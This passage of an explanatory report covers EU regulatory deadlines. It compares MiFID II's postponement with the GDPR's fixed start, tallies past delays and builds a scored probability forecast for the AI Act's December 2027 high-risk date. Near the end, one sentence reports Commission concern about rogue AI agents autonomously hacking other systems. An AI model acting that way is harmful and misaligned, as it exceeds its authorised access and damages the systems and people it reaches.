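In the United States, regulators can issue a "no-action letter", a statement that staff will not recommend enforcement in a given situation. EU regulators had no such formal power when MiFID II started. French officials and members of the European Parliament pushed for a similar power, as Risk.net reported in *EU seeks US-style freedom to delay rules*. Legislators gave ESMA and the EU's banking and insurance authorities a version of this power from 1 January 2020, according to the legal scholars van Rijsbergen and Rogge.

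The EU's no-action letter is weaker than its name suggests. ESMA issued its first on 29 April 2020, one day before providers of financial benchmarks had to start publishing environmental and social information. The detailed rules for this duty did not yet exist. ESMA asked national authorities to take this into account in their enforcement, but acknowledged that neither it nor they could set aside EU law.

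In December 2025 the Commission proposed to widen the grounds for these letters, for example to cover market developments that make compliance disproportionately costly. It also proposed requiring a case to be "urgent and unforeseen" rather than "exceptional". ISDA fears that this could exclude problems firms have already reported to ESMA, because they might no longer count as unforeseen. It wants the Commission to be able to suspend legal requirements for a limited time, as it already can for some derivatives rules. Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA delays 2026 work pending MISP negotiations* (2026) reports that the proposal was still under negotiation in June 2026.

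### The duties that legislators later cut

Two of MiFID II's more disputed duties did not last in their original form. The first concerned best execution, the duty to get clients the best possible result when carrying out their orders. MiFID II kept the core of this duty but added public reports. Trading venues had to publish data on their execution quality every quarter, and investment firms had to publish their five most-used venues every year. In 2021, Directive (EU) 2021/338 suspended the venues' reports until February 2023 because hardly anyone read them. ESMA then asked national authorities not to prioritise enforcing the requirement to publish them, and in 2024 Directive (EU) 2024/790 abolished both kinds of report.

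The second duty concerned research. Fund managers used to pay brokers a single commission for carrying out trades and for their analysts' research. The rules required separate payments, or "unbundling", which Hopefner (2018) lists among MiFID II's four major changes. In a survey for CFA Institute's *MiFID II new paradigm for research*, most asset managers planned to pay for research themselves rather than charge clients. The 2021 directive allowed joint payments again for research on companies worth up to €1 billion, and Directive (EU) 2024/2811 extended this to companies of any size from June 2026.

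| Work | What happened to the duty | What the work was worth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Client codes and trade reports | Legislators kept it | Almost all of its value |
| Venues' quarterly reports | Suspended after three years, then abolished | Little beyond the underlying data |
| Firms' annual venue lists | Abolished after six years | The monitoring of venues, but not the report |
| Separate payment for research | Optional for smaller companies after four years, for all after eight | Most of it, since firms may still pay separately |

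Suppose a venue spent €330,000 building its quarterly report. It published about eleven reports before the suspension made the template worthless, so the build cost about €30,000 per report. Finishing a year early would not have helped, because the first report was not due until mid-2018. Waiting a few months would not have avoided the expense either, because the suspension came three years after the rule took effect.

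Research was a different case because the hard part was a commercial decision. In mid-2017, most of the 23 people who answered JWG's question on research did not yet know how they would pay for it. A fund manager that decided early had more time to negotiate prices with brokers and cancel research it did not use. The resulting savings lasted after the rule was loosened. A manager that built special accounts to charge clients for research benefited less from that spending if it later went back to joint payments.

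## Study a rule that kept its date: the GDPR

Less than five months after MiFID II finally started, companies across the EU had to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another large law that many were not ready for. The GDPR governs how organisations collect, use and share personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it applied from 25 May 2018, the date in the original text. Guidelines and national laws were late, as they had been for MiFID II, but the Commission never proposed postponing it.

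Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent or its own "legitimate interest". It must also tell people what it does with their data, keep a register of those activities, and report most data breaches to an authority within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 4 May 2016, which gave companies 751 days to prepare. The AI Act originally gave providers of Annex III high-risk systems the same number of days.

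### What came late

The national data protection authorities write the GDPR guidelines together, first as the Article 29 Working Party and, since the law began to apply, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

| Guidelines on | Final version | Distance from 25 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection officers | 5 April 2017 | 13 months before |
| Impact assessments for risky uses of data | 4 October 2017 | 7 months before |
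| Reporting data breaches | 6 February 2018 | 15 weeks before |
| Consent | 10 April 2018 | 45 days before |
| Telling people how their data is used | 11 April 2018 | 44 days before |
| Which organisations outside the EU must comply | 12 November 2019 | 18 months after |
| Who counts as a "controller" or a "processor" | 7 July 2021 | 3 years after |

The last row is the most surprising, because a company's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. In the meantime, companies relied on an opinion about these roles that the authorities had published under the old directive. On consent, companies had a public draft from late November 2017, six months before the GDPR applied, and the final text six weeks before it applied.

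National laws were late too. The GDPR applies directly, but it lets each country decide some points, such as the age, from 13 to 16, at which a child can consent to online services. Each country also had to give its data protection authority the necessary powers. In January 2018 the Commission reported that only Germany and Austria had adopted their laws. In May Věra Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, expected eight countries to miss the start date. Slovenia's law took effect only in January 2023.

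A companion law to the GDPR was never adopted. In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation, with new rules on cookies and the confidentiality of messages, and wanted it to apply from the same day as the GDPR. The Council did not agree on a position until February 2021, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Websites have therefore had to follow both the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which determines when they need consent for a cookie, and the GDPR, which determines what counts as consent. A company that put off redesigning its cookie banner until the new regulation was ready would have waited in vain for almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply.

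### How ready companies and authorities were

The British government ran the best survey of readiness before the GDPR began to apply, polling a random sample of 1,519 businesses and 569 charities in late 2017. Only 38% of the businesses had heard of the GDPR, and 27% of those had made any changes to prepare for it.

Surveys of larger or better-informed companies gave higher but still low numbers. In spring 2018, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery and the Ponemon Institute, a research company, asked about 1,000 companies in the United States and Europe when they would comply. Some 40% expected to do so only after the deadline, and another 8% did not know. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, surveyed 600 privacy, legal and IT professionals in June 2018, after the law had started to apply. Only 20% thought their companies fully complied, and 27% said they had not started implementing it.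 McDermott and TrustArc both earn money from compliance work, and all the answers were self-assessments, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but both surveys suggest that many companies missed the date.

Many supervisors were not ready either. Of the 24 authorities that answered a Reuters survey in May 2018, 17 said they did not yet have the money, or would at first lack the powers, to carry out their GDPR duties.

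Regulators took different public positions on leniency. Elizabeth Denham, the British information commissioner, ruled out a grace period because organisations had already had two years. The French authority, CNIL, said it would enforce long-standing principles from the first day. For new duties, such as impact assessments, it did not generally intend to punish companies in the first months if they were acting in good faith. This resembles the FCA's promise on MiFID II, and here too a company needed records to show what it had tried to do.

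### How quickly enforcement came

Companies reported breaches long before authorities issued many fines. The law firm DLA Piper counted more than 59,000 breach notifications in the GDPR's first eight months, and 91 fines, most of them small. The first large fine came on 21 January 2019, when CNIL fined Google €50 million for giving users unclear information and failing to get valid consent for personalised advertising.

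That case began with complaints, one of them filed by the Austrian privacy group noyb on the day the GDPR started to apply. The group also complained about Facebook and Instagram that day. CNIL could decide the Google case alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went through the GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases, in which the authority in the country of the company's main EU office leads and the others can object. For most large American technology companies, that country is Ireland. The Irish authority announced its decision, with fines of €390 million, in January 2023, four years and seven months after the complaints, compared with eight months for the Google case.

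In November 2025, Parliament and the Council adopted a separate regulation to speed up such cases. It normally gives authorities 15 months to complete a cross-border investigation, but it applies only from April 2027.

A company that complied a few months late in 2018 was unlikely to be fined early, but losing customers was often a more immediate risk. The GDPR requires a controller to have a written contract with every processor, so a software supplier that processed personal data without one could lose business clients in the first week, even if regulators took no action.

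### What compliance cost and changed

When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it expected a single EU law to save businesses €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. Before the law began to apply, the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY estimated that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion to prepare. The two figures measure different things, but few companies found that the GDPR saved them money.

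Economists have since measured how the law changed businesses, usually by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones, or companies before and after May 2018.

- Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the start, EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American companies. By the economists' estimate, the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.
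- Chen, Frey and Presidente, in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), compared companies in 61 countries according to how much their industries sold to the EU. Profits of exposed companies fell by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Small technology companies lost the most, and the largest showed no clear loss.
- Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, in *Regulating Privacy Online* (2024), studied 1,084 companies that used Adobe's web analytics. Recorded page views and online sales from EU users each fell by about 12%. Part of that drop is only a gap in the records, because users who refuse tracking disappear from the data.
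- Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology vendors on more than 27,000 websites. Websites used 15% fewer vendors shortly after the start, but the number had recovered by the end of 2018.

Slow enforcement may explain the last result. Websites seem to have cut vendors when they feared fines and added them back when few fines came, although the economists could not observe the websites' reasons directly.

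All four studies measure the cost of operating under the GDPR, but none compares companies that prepared early with companies that waited, so they cannot show whether preparing early was worthwhile. The best available evidence on that question is what later happened to each kind of work.

### Work that lasted and work that companies redid

The data inventory has lasted best of the work companies did to prepare for the GDPR. To fill in its register, a company had to find out what personal data it held, where the data was, why it was there and who received it. In November 2026 members of the European Parliament adopted a change that would free companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full register, except for high-risk activities, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). The change is part of another simplification package, Omnibus IV. A company that drops the register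 will still need most of this knowledge, because it cannot answer a customer who asks for a copy of their data, or assess a breach, without knowing what it holds.

Breach procedures have also lasted, and the 72-hour reporting deadline has not changed since 2018. The Commission now wants to extend it to 96 hours and limit reports to breaches that pose a high risk. A company would then have to change its reporting threshold and form, but could keep its system for detecting breaches and deciding who must act.

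Consent notices fared much worse. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not consent. In May 2020 the EDPB added that scrolling down a page is not consent either. CNIL then required French websites to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, and gave them until the end of March 2021 to comply. Many notices had been defective from the start. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 British websites that used one of the five most popular consent tools, and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements it drew from the law.

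Contracts for sending data outside the EU needed the most rework, mainly because of court rulings. Suppose that in 2018 an online shop used an American company to send its newsletter, relying on Privacy Shield, an EU–US arrangement for data transfers. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020, so the shop signed the Commission's standard contract clauses, which dated from 2010. The Commission replaced those clauses in June 2021, and the shop had to sign the new ones by 27 December 2022. Since July 2023 it has been able to rely on a new EU–US arrangement instead, if its supplier has joined.

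The shop had changed its legal paperwork three times in three years. Each time, it first had to find out which suppliers received customer data and in which countries. If it had recorded these details in its 2018 inventory, it could look them up in an hour. Otherwise it had to search through its contracts again.

### Reopening the GDPR

The GDPR had applied for more than seven years before the Commission proposed to amend its main duties. It did so on 19 November 2025 in the data omnibus, a proposal on data rules separate from the AI Omnibus it presented the same day. Two days later, it showed national officials slides that were circulated as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2025). The slides put the expected savings from the whole digital package at €5 billion by 2029. They also report that the companies and organisations the Commission had consulted saw the GDPR as balanced and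 made "no call for a general reopening", though some wanted targeted changes.

Noyb called the plan "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. According to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"*, almost every group in Parliament criticised it and warned against weakening protections for the benefit of large technology companies.

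The most disputed change concerned pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under the proposal, such data would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no means of identifying the people behind the codes (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The EU's data protection authorities objected, and member states had opposed the change since February 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

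The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The governments had changed much of the proposal:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower for pseudonymised data | Keep the definition, add rules on pseudonymisation |
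| Training AI on personal data | Allowed as a legitimate interest, with safeguards | The same, with a right to object |
| Cookies | Move the rules into the GDPR; users can refuse once, in their browser | Keep the ePrivacy Directive, with more exceptions to consent |
| Reporting incidents | One portal for the whole EU | A portal in each member state |

A company that rebuilt its databases in early 2026 to benefit from the narrower definition would have prepared for a text that one of the two legislators has since rejected.

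Parliament has not agreed on its own position. In June its civil liberties committee was working from a draft that would delete several of the proposed easings, according to Tar (2026), in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The two lead negotiators want opposite things and had more than 1,500 amendments to work through, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said she would accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right EPP, the largest group, called for real deregulation. Parliament planned to settle its position in February 2027, and talks with the Council can start only after that. On 7 December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks inside Parliament had paused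 because of a split within the EPP. The confederation wants the simplification to go further, but the pause still makes the February date look optimistic.

The two omnibus proposals started on the same day. The AI Omnibus became law after 250 days, but after 383 days the data omnibus had not reached negotiations between the institutions. The Council had planned to vote on both on 29 June 2026, but it adopted only the AI law and postponed the other because governments disagreed about its content, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. The AI Omnibus had to become law before 2 August. The data omnibus has no such deadline because the GDPR already applies and no new obligations take effect if talks fail, so legislators can negotiate for longer.

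### Why one date moved and the other held

Several obvious explanations fail because they fit both MiFID II and the GDPR.

| | MiFID II | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules or guidance late | Yes | Yes |
| National laws late | Yes | Yes |
| Many companies unready | Yes | Yes |
| An older EU law covered the gap | Yes | Yes |
| Companies needed a shared system that did not exist | Yes, ESMA's database | No |
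| A supervisor asked for more time | Yes, 15 months ahead | No |
| The Commission proposed a delay | Yes | No |

The missing database is the strongest explanation for why MiFID II was delayed and the GDPR was not. No bank could fully comply with MiFID II without the database, however much it spent. Under the GDPR, a company could write its own register, notices and contracts without waiting for anyone. Late guidelines made that work riskier but did not prevent it.

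ESMA's request for more time also mattered because it gave the Commission an official reason to act. But ESMA asked because the systems would be late, so its request is hard to treat as a separate cause. Data protection authorities complained about money and staff in 2018 but did not ask for a postponement.

It is harder to tell how much political opposition a delay would have met. Parliament had backed its version of the GDPR in 2014 by 621 votes to 10, after dealing with almost 4,000 amendments, and few members would have wanted to start again. In March 2018, ten weeks before the GDPR began to apply, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Postponing the law after that would have looked like a favour to Facebook. But no one proposed a postponement, so nobody knows how Parliament would have voted. The anger over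 the data omnibus is only indirect evidence, because that proposal would change what the GDPR requires, while a postponement would have changed only its start date.

The AI Act shows that broad support does not guarantee a law will keep its date. Like the GDPR, it protects fundamental rights, and Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, yet legislators postponed its high-risk duties two years later. If, as Caroli argues, providers could have complied without harmonised standards, the technical case for that delay was weaker than for MiFID II. The political conditions had changed more. The Commission was already looking for rules to ease, and late standards gave it a reason to propose a delay.

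## Estimate the chance that a date will move

Comparing MiFID II with the GDPR helps to explain why legislators postpone a law, but two cases cannot show how often they do it. For that, a company needs more cases and a way to turn them into a probability. Forecasters have a standard procedure, and a compliance team can go through it in an afternoon:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar to the one in question.
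2. Count how often the event happened in those cases. That share is the base rate.
3. Adjust the rate for signals in the present case, according to what those signals proved worth in the past.
4. Check whether legislators still have time to pass a new law.
5. Write down a probability for an exactly described event with a closing date.
6. Score the forecast when the date arrives.

The count comes early because people who start from the news about one law tend to forget how such cases usually end.

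### Fifteen fixed dates

Each EU rule in the table had a fixed application date. "Time to prepare" is the number of days from the law's publication to that date, and "warning" is the number of days from publication of the first postponement to the original date.

| Rule | Original date | Time to prepare | Outcome | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II (insurers' capital) | 1 November 2012 | 1,050 | Moved twice, to January 2016 | 48 |
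| PRIIPs (fact sheets for small investors) | 31 December 2016 | 753 | Moved to January 2018 | 8 |
| MiFID II (financial trading) | 3 January 2017 | 936 | Moved to January 2018 | 187 |
| Medical devices | 26 May 2020 | 1,117 | Moved to May 2021 | 32 |
| Deforestation-free products | 30 December 2024 | 570 | Moved twice, to December 2026 | 7 |
| Sustainability reporting, second group of companies | Financial year 2025 | 747 | Moved to financial year 2027 | None |
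| Battery supply-chain checks | 18 August 2025 | 752 | Moved to August 2027 | 19 |
| AI Act, Annex III high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 751 | Moved to December 2027 | 9 |
| Sustainability due diligence in supply chains | 26 July 2027 | 1,116 | Moved twice, to July 2029 | 831 |
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | 751 | Kept | |
| Digital Markets Act (largest platforms) | 2 May 2023 | 202 | Kept | |
| Digital Services Act (online content) | 17 February 2024 | 478 | Kept | |
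| MiCA (crypto-assets), main part | 30 December 2024 | 570 | Kept | |
| DORA (IT security in finance) | 17 January 2025 | 752 | Kept | |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 386 | Kept | |

Legislators moved nine of the fifteen dates, or 60%. Longer preparation times did not make dates more likely to hold. The median preparation time was 753 days for the dates that moved and 524 for those that held. MiCA and the deforestation law appeared in the same issue of the Official Journal, on 9 June 2023, and were due to start on the same day. MiCA's crypto rules started on time, but importers of coffee, cocoa and timber learned a week before the deforestation law's deadline that they had another year.

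In seven of the nine cases, the postponement was published fewer than 50 days before the old date. For sustainability reporting, the new date became law in April 2025, the fourth month of the financial year that companies were supposed to report on. The length of the postponements varied much less. All of them, including the second ones, lasted between 12 and 24 months, most commonly 12.

The 60% is too high as a general rate because the list is hand-picked, and postponed laws get more attention than laws that start on schedule. Clifford Chance, in *How Long Is the EU Legislative Process?* (2025), counted 46 EU financial laws passed under the 2019–24 Commission, and the table includes only a few of them. If the list leaves out ten rules that kept their dates, the rate falls to 9 in 25, or 36%. The list also counts one directive twice, because it moved the dates of both sustainability laws.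 A better estimate would check the date of every law on a complete list like Clifford Chance's. For a large, contested EU law, 40% is a more sensible starting point than 60%.

### What each signal was worth

A signal helps a forecaster if it appeared before the dates that moved and not before the dates that held.

| Signal | Nine dates that moved | Six dates that held |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council both back a later date | 9 | 0 |
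| The Commission proposes a postponement | 9 | 0 |
| A supervisor formally asks for more time | 1 | 0 |
| Standards, guidance or official systems are late | 7 | 4 |

Late standards and guidance are the signal companies cite most, but the weakest in the table. Seven of the eleven rules with late documents moved (64%), so this signal raises the estimate by only four points. The other four, the GDPR, DORA, MiCA and the rules on general-purpose models, started on schedule. Late documents are normal, and Clifford Chance found that supervisors sometimes finished the technical standards for financial laws only after the laws had begun to apply.

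A date is more likely to move when companies lack something they need in order to comply than when preparations are merely late. MiFID II needed ESMA's database, PRIIPs needed binding rules on the contents of the fact sheets, and the battery law needed outside bodies to verify the checks. None of the six rules whose dates held was missing anything essential. But essential items are much easier to recognise after a postponement than before, and the AI Act is disputed because Caroli thinks providers could have complied without the standards.

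A formal request from a supervisor is rare, and ESMA's letter on MiFID II is the only clear example here. It was valuable because the public heard of it early, 420 days before the deadline. The nearest equivalent for the AI Act came on 5 June 2025, 423 days before the high-risk duties were due. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Andrews reported the remark in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, along with a Czech proposal for a two-year delay to everything not yet in force. Virkkunen's words deserved more weight than the Czech minister's, because only the Commission can propose an amendment.

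Once the Commission proposes easing a deadline, the date is very likely to move. For the nine dates that moved, legislators acted on ten such proposals, counting second postponements, and all ten ended in a later date. Ten out of ten does not make the next case certain, so a common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 11 in 12, or 92%. Legislators can still change the details. In October 2025 the Commission proposed a later deforestation deadline only for the smallest companies, with a six-month grace period on enforcement for the others, but legislators gave every company a later date.

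This signal comes late. One year before the original date, the Commission had proposed a postponement in only one of the nine cases, the due diligence law. A company that sees no proposal twelve months ahead therefore learns almost nothing about whether the date will hold.

Once Parliament and the Council back the same new date, the remaining risk is that a dispute over something else delays its adoption. IAPP noted that by 5 February 2026 both institutions' drafts had the same two dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The talks on 28 April still failed after about twelve hours because negotiators could not agree on exemptions for AI in products. Germany wanted industrial AI out of the Act and ten member states opposed this, according to *Europe's AI Rulebook Cracks* in the technology newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

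### What official denials are worth

In July 2025, executives of 46 large European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered that there would be "no stop the clock, no grace period, no pause". Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed a delay. Regnier's statement covered two deadlines, and one of them did not move, though many people remember the episode as a broken promise.

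| Who denied a delay, and when | Deadline | Time left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission, mid-2024 | Deforestation law, December 2024 | About six months | Moved |
| EU financial supervisors, 4 December 2024 | DORA, January 2025 | 44 days | Kept |
| Head of the AI Office, mid-2025 | General-purpose models, August 2025 | One to two months | Kept |
| Commission spokesman, 4 July 2025 | General-purpose models, August 2025 | 29 days | Kept |
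| Commission spokesman, 4 July 2025 | High-risk duties, August 2026 | 394 days | Moved |

The three denials about a deadline less than two months away were right, and the two about a later deadline were wrong. This is mostly because of how long a postponement takes. Only three of the ten postponements in the next table took less than two months from proposal to publication, and only one took less than six weeks. The Commission had not proposed to move either of the deadlines that held, so a company could have judged a delay unlikely without the denials. A denial about a distant deadline only describes the law on the day it is made, because a spokesman cannot commit the Commission to what it will propose in the autumn.

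Officials who defend one deadline often hint in the same speech that others may move. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA around July 2025, quoted Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, as insisting that the August 2025 deadline "will stand and be enforced". Sioli added that officials were drafting a simplification package so that the later deadlines would not "bury companies" in red tape. Listeners could have treated the first deadline as firm and the others as open. The first deadline did stand, but the AI Office's enforcement powers began a year later.

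### Check whether there is still time

An EU deadline moves only if a new law appears in the Official Journal before the deadline or soon after. Financial laws passed under the 2019–24 Commission took 25 months on average from proposal to publication, according to Clifford Chance. Emergency laws during the Covid pandemic took two to nine months, and the fastest other law, on financial benchmarks, took seven. A forecaster using the 25-month average would conclude that the AI Act's December 2027 date was already safe, since the Commission would have had to propose a new law by early November 2025.

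That average comes from the wrong reference class, because laws that postpone a deadline are usually short and everyone involved knows when they must be finished.

| Postponement | Days left when the Commission made its proposal | Days from proposal to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, 2020 | 53 | 21 |
| PRIIPs, 2016 | 52 | 44 |
| Sustainability reporting, 2025 | None; the financial year had begun | 49 |
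| Deforestation, 2025 | 70 | 63 |
| Batteries, 2025 | 89 | 70 |
| Solvency II, 2013 | 91 | 77 |
| Deforestation, 2024 | 89 | 82 |
| Solvency II, 2012 | 169 | 121 |
| MiFID II, 2016 | 328 | 141 |
| AI Omnibus, 2026 | 256 | 247 |

The median is about two and a half months. The AI Omnibus took eight months because legislators also used it to rewrite other parts of the Act. *Legislative Duration in the European Union* (Hobmaier, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Munich, found that Commission proposals took longer to become law when they were complex or when governments were divided over them between left and right. Complex proposals with little conflict were more likely to pass within a given time than simple proposals with a lot of conflict. A forecaster should therefore check whether a proposal to change dates also contains other provisions that governments will fight over.

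The wait continues after Parliament votes, until the change is published. Clifford Chance found that the gap between vote and publication ranged from under a month to almost nine months. For the AI Omnibus, it was 38 days.

American state legislatures work to a different calendar. Colorado's AI law, signed in May 2024, put duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. It was due to apply from 1 February 2026. A bill to change it failed in early May 2025, days before the annual session ended, and the next session would open only weeks before the deadline. In August the governor called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and legislators also moved the date to 30 June 2026, giving companies 157 days' notice before the original deadline. In May 2026, again shortly before the law was due to apply, they replaced it with a narrower one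 that applies from January 2027. A forecaster should look up when a state's legislature sits, because if a session closes without passing a change, the date usually stays the same until the next session.

### How public forecasts fared

Several journalists, lawyers and analysts made forecasts about the AI Act's dates before the outcome was known.

In June 2025 Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Parliament's position was hard to predict and that the Commission was "heavily divided". On 2 July Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) concluded that the timetable was no longer certain, which was true but too vague to test. Bologa made a much more precise forecast at about the same time. In the most probable scenario, the first bans would stay, while the duties on general-purpose models and the high-risk regime would be delayed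 by 12 to 24 months. Bologa was right about the high-risk dates, which moved by 16 and 12 months, but the duties on general-purpose models, then only weeks away, started on time.

The trade press predicted the timing well. On 6 August, *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a decision on the high-risk duties would come in September at the earliest, and it came in November. Two days before the proposal, *EU AI Act’s high-risk regime faces lengthy pause, with tight approval schedule* (Bertuzzi, 2025) predicted a pause of 12 to 15 months; the actual maximum was 16. On the day of the proposal, Euronews (2025) reported that high-risk systems "will now not" face the full rules until December 2027. The date proved correct, but the report presented a proposal as fact eight months before it became law.

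Early in 2026, the law firm Kennedys wrote in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that it expected legislators to adopt the postponement, partly because the duties themselves would not change. Legislators did adopt it, but they rejected the Commission's plan to make the start date depend on the availability of standards. Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gave the best forecast of the timetable. In February she reported Parliament officials' view that companies would have no clarity before May and that, optimistically, the law would be in force by late July. Legislators reached a deal on 7 May, and the law followed on 27 July.

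Even well-informed people got the timing of the final step wrong. After the talks failed in April, DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* and the newsletter Roko's Basilisk both gave 13 May as the date of the next round, but the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The newsletter did correctly predict that the deal would include limited exemptions for products under existing safety laws and keep medical devices inside the Act.

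None of these forecasts included a probability, so nobody can score them exactly. Forecasting platforms do publish probabilities. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) drew 92 forecasters on Metaculus, where members of the public predict events. They settled on 99%, and the answer was yes. But the question concerned the content of the law, which legislators had agreed on seven months before Metaculus resolved the question in July 2024, so the result is no evidence about how well a crowd predicts postponements.

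### Will 2 December 2027 hold?

The seller of CV-sorting software needs to estimate the chance that its own deadline will move. It needs to define that event exactly, so that nobody can dispute the result later. The event is that a law published in the Official Journal by 2 December 2027 moves the start of the high-risk duties for all Annex III systems to a later date. Changes to the duties themselves do not count, nor does an extension for small companies alone.

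The best comparison is with laws that legislators have already postponed once. Six such laws in the table have since either started on their second date or been postponed again. Solvency II, the deforestation law and the due-diligence law were postponed again, which is 50%. MiFID II, PRIIPs and the medical-device law started on their second date, although legislators later gave older medical devices more time. The sample is tiny and may overrepresent repeated postponements, which are more memorable than single ones, so 40% is a better starting estimate.

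Some news from late 2026 points to another delay. The European Parliament reported in October that most of the standards were still unfinished, though late standards should raise the estimate only a little. Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog that the amending law only bought time, which suggests that the pressure will return. The Commission is also reviewing all its digital rules together in a "digital fitness check". The consultation closed on 11 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Fitness Check*, and the results will probably come in early 2027. Virkkunen intends to continue a "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital laws, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published on 4 November.

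In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published the same day, the European Commission promises more simplification of digital rules and plans to postpone some duties under the Methane Regulation. It is therefore still willing to move dates. But the programme opens with a list of dangers that includes "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems", and the AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. The incidents involve general-purpose models, not CV-sorting software, but a second delay to the AI Act would be harder to defend while they are in the news.

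The Commission would have to propose a new law by 2 April 2027 if it took eight months to pass, as the AI Omnibus did, or by early October if it took two. A review that reports in early 2027 leaves almost no time to prepare a broad reform of the Act by April. The Commission could instead propose changes to the dates separately from changes to the content, as it did with the sustainability laws in February 2025. It presented both proposals on the same day, and the one on dates became law in seven weeks, while the one on content took a year.

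With these points in mind, the chance that the Commission proposes a general delay by early October is about 35%, slightly below the starting rate. This is a judgement, and another careful forecaster might say 25% or 45%. The past record suggests a 90% chance that legislators would adopt such a proposal in time. There is also a small chance, perhaps 3%, of an even later proposal, or of legislators adding the new date to another law already under negotiation. The sum is:

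0.35 × 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.345

The forecast is therefore about a 35% chance that the date moves. If it does, the past record suggests a new date about a year later, around the end of 2028.

The forecast should change as time passes without a proposal. Suppose that the 35% consists of 10 points for a proposal by 2 April, 17 for April to July, and 8 for August to early October. Removing the periods that have passed gives the following:

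| Date, if the Commission has proposed nothing by then | Chance that the deadline moves |
|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | 35% |
| 2 April 2027 | 28% |
| 31 July 2027 | 14% |
| 2 October 2027 | 5% |

For example, by the end of July, 27 of the 100 points have been ruled out. The remaining routes to a delay account for 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.03, or about 10 of the 73 points left, so the chance of a delay is about 14%. A proposal before October would immediately raise that chance to about 90%.

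### Score the forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one adviser had put the chance of a delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties at 20% and another at 80%. Legislators did delay them, so the first adviser scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the second scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

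Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the second adviser had also given 80% for a delay to the duties on general-purpose models, that forecast would have scored 0.64, because those duties started on time. The adviser's average score across the two forecasts would be 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% both times.

The 35% forecast for December 2027 will score 0.42 if the date moves and 0.12 if it holds. Neither result would prove much, since an event with a 35% chance happens about one time in three. A company can judge its forecasts only by averaging the scores of many. It can make a forecast for each upcoming duty on its list, starting with the deadline for national sandboxes in August 2027 and the Annex I date in August 2028, and record the date, the probability and the main reason for each.

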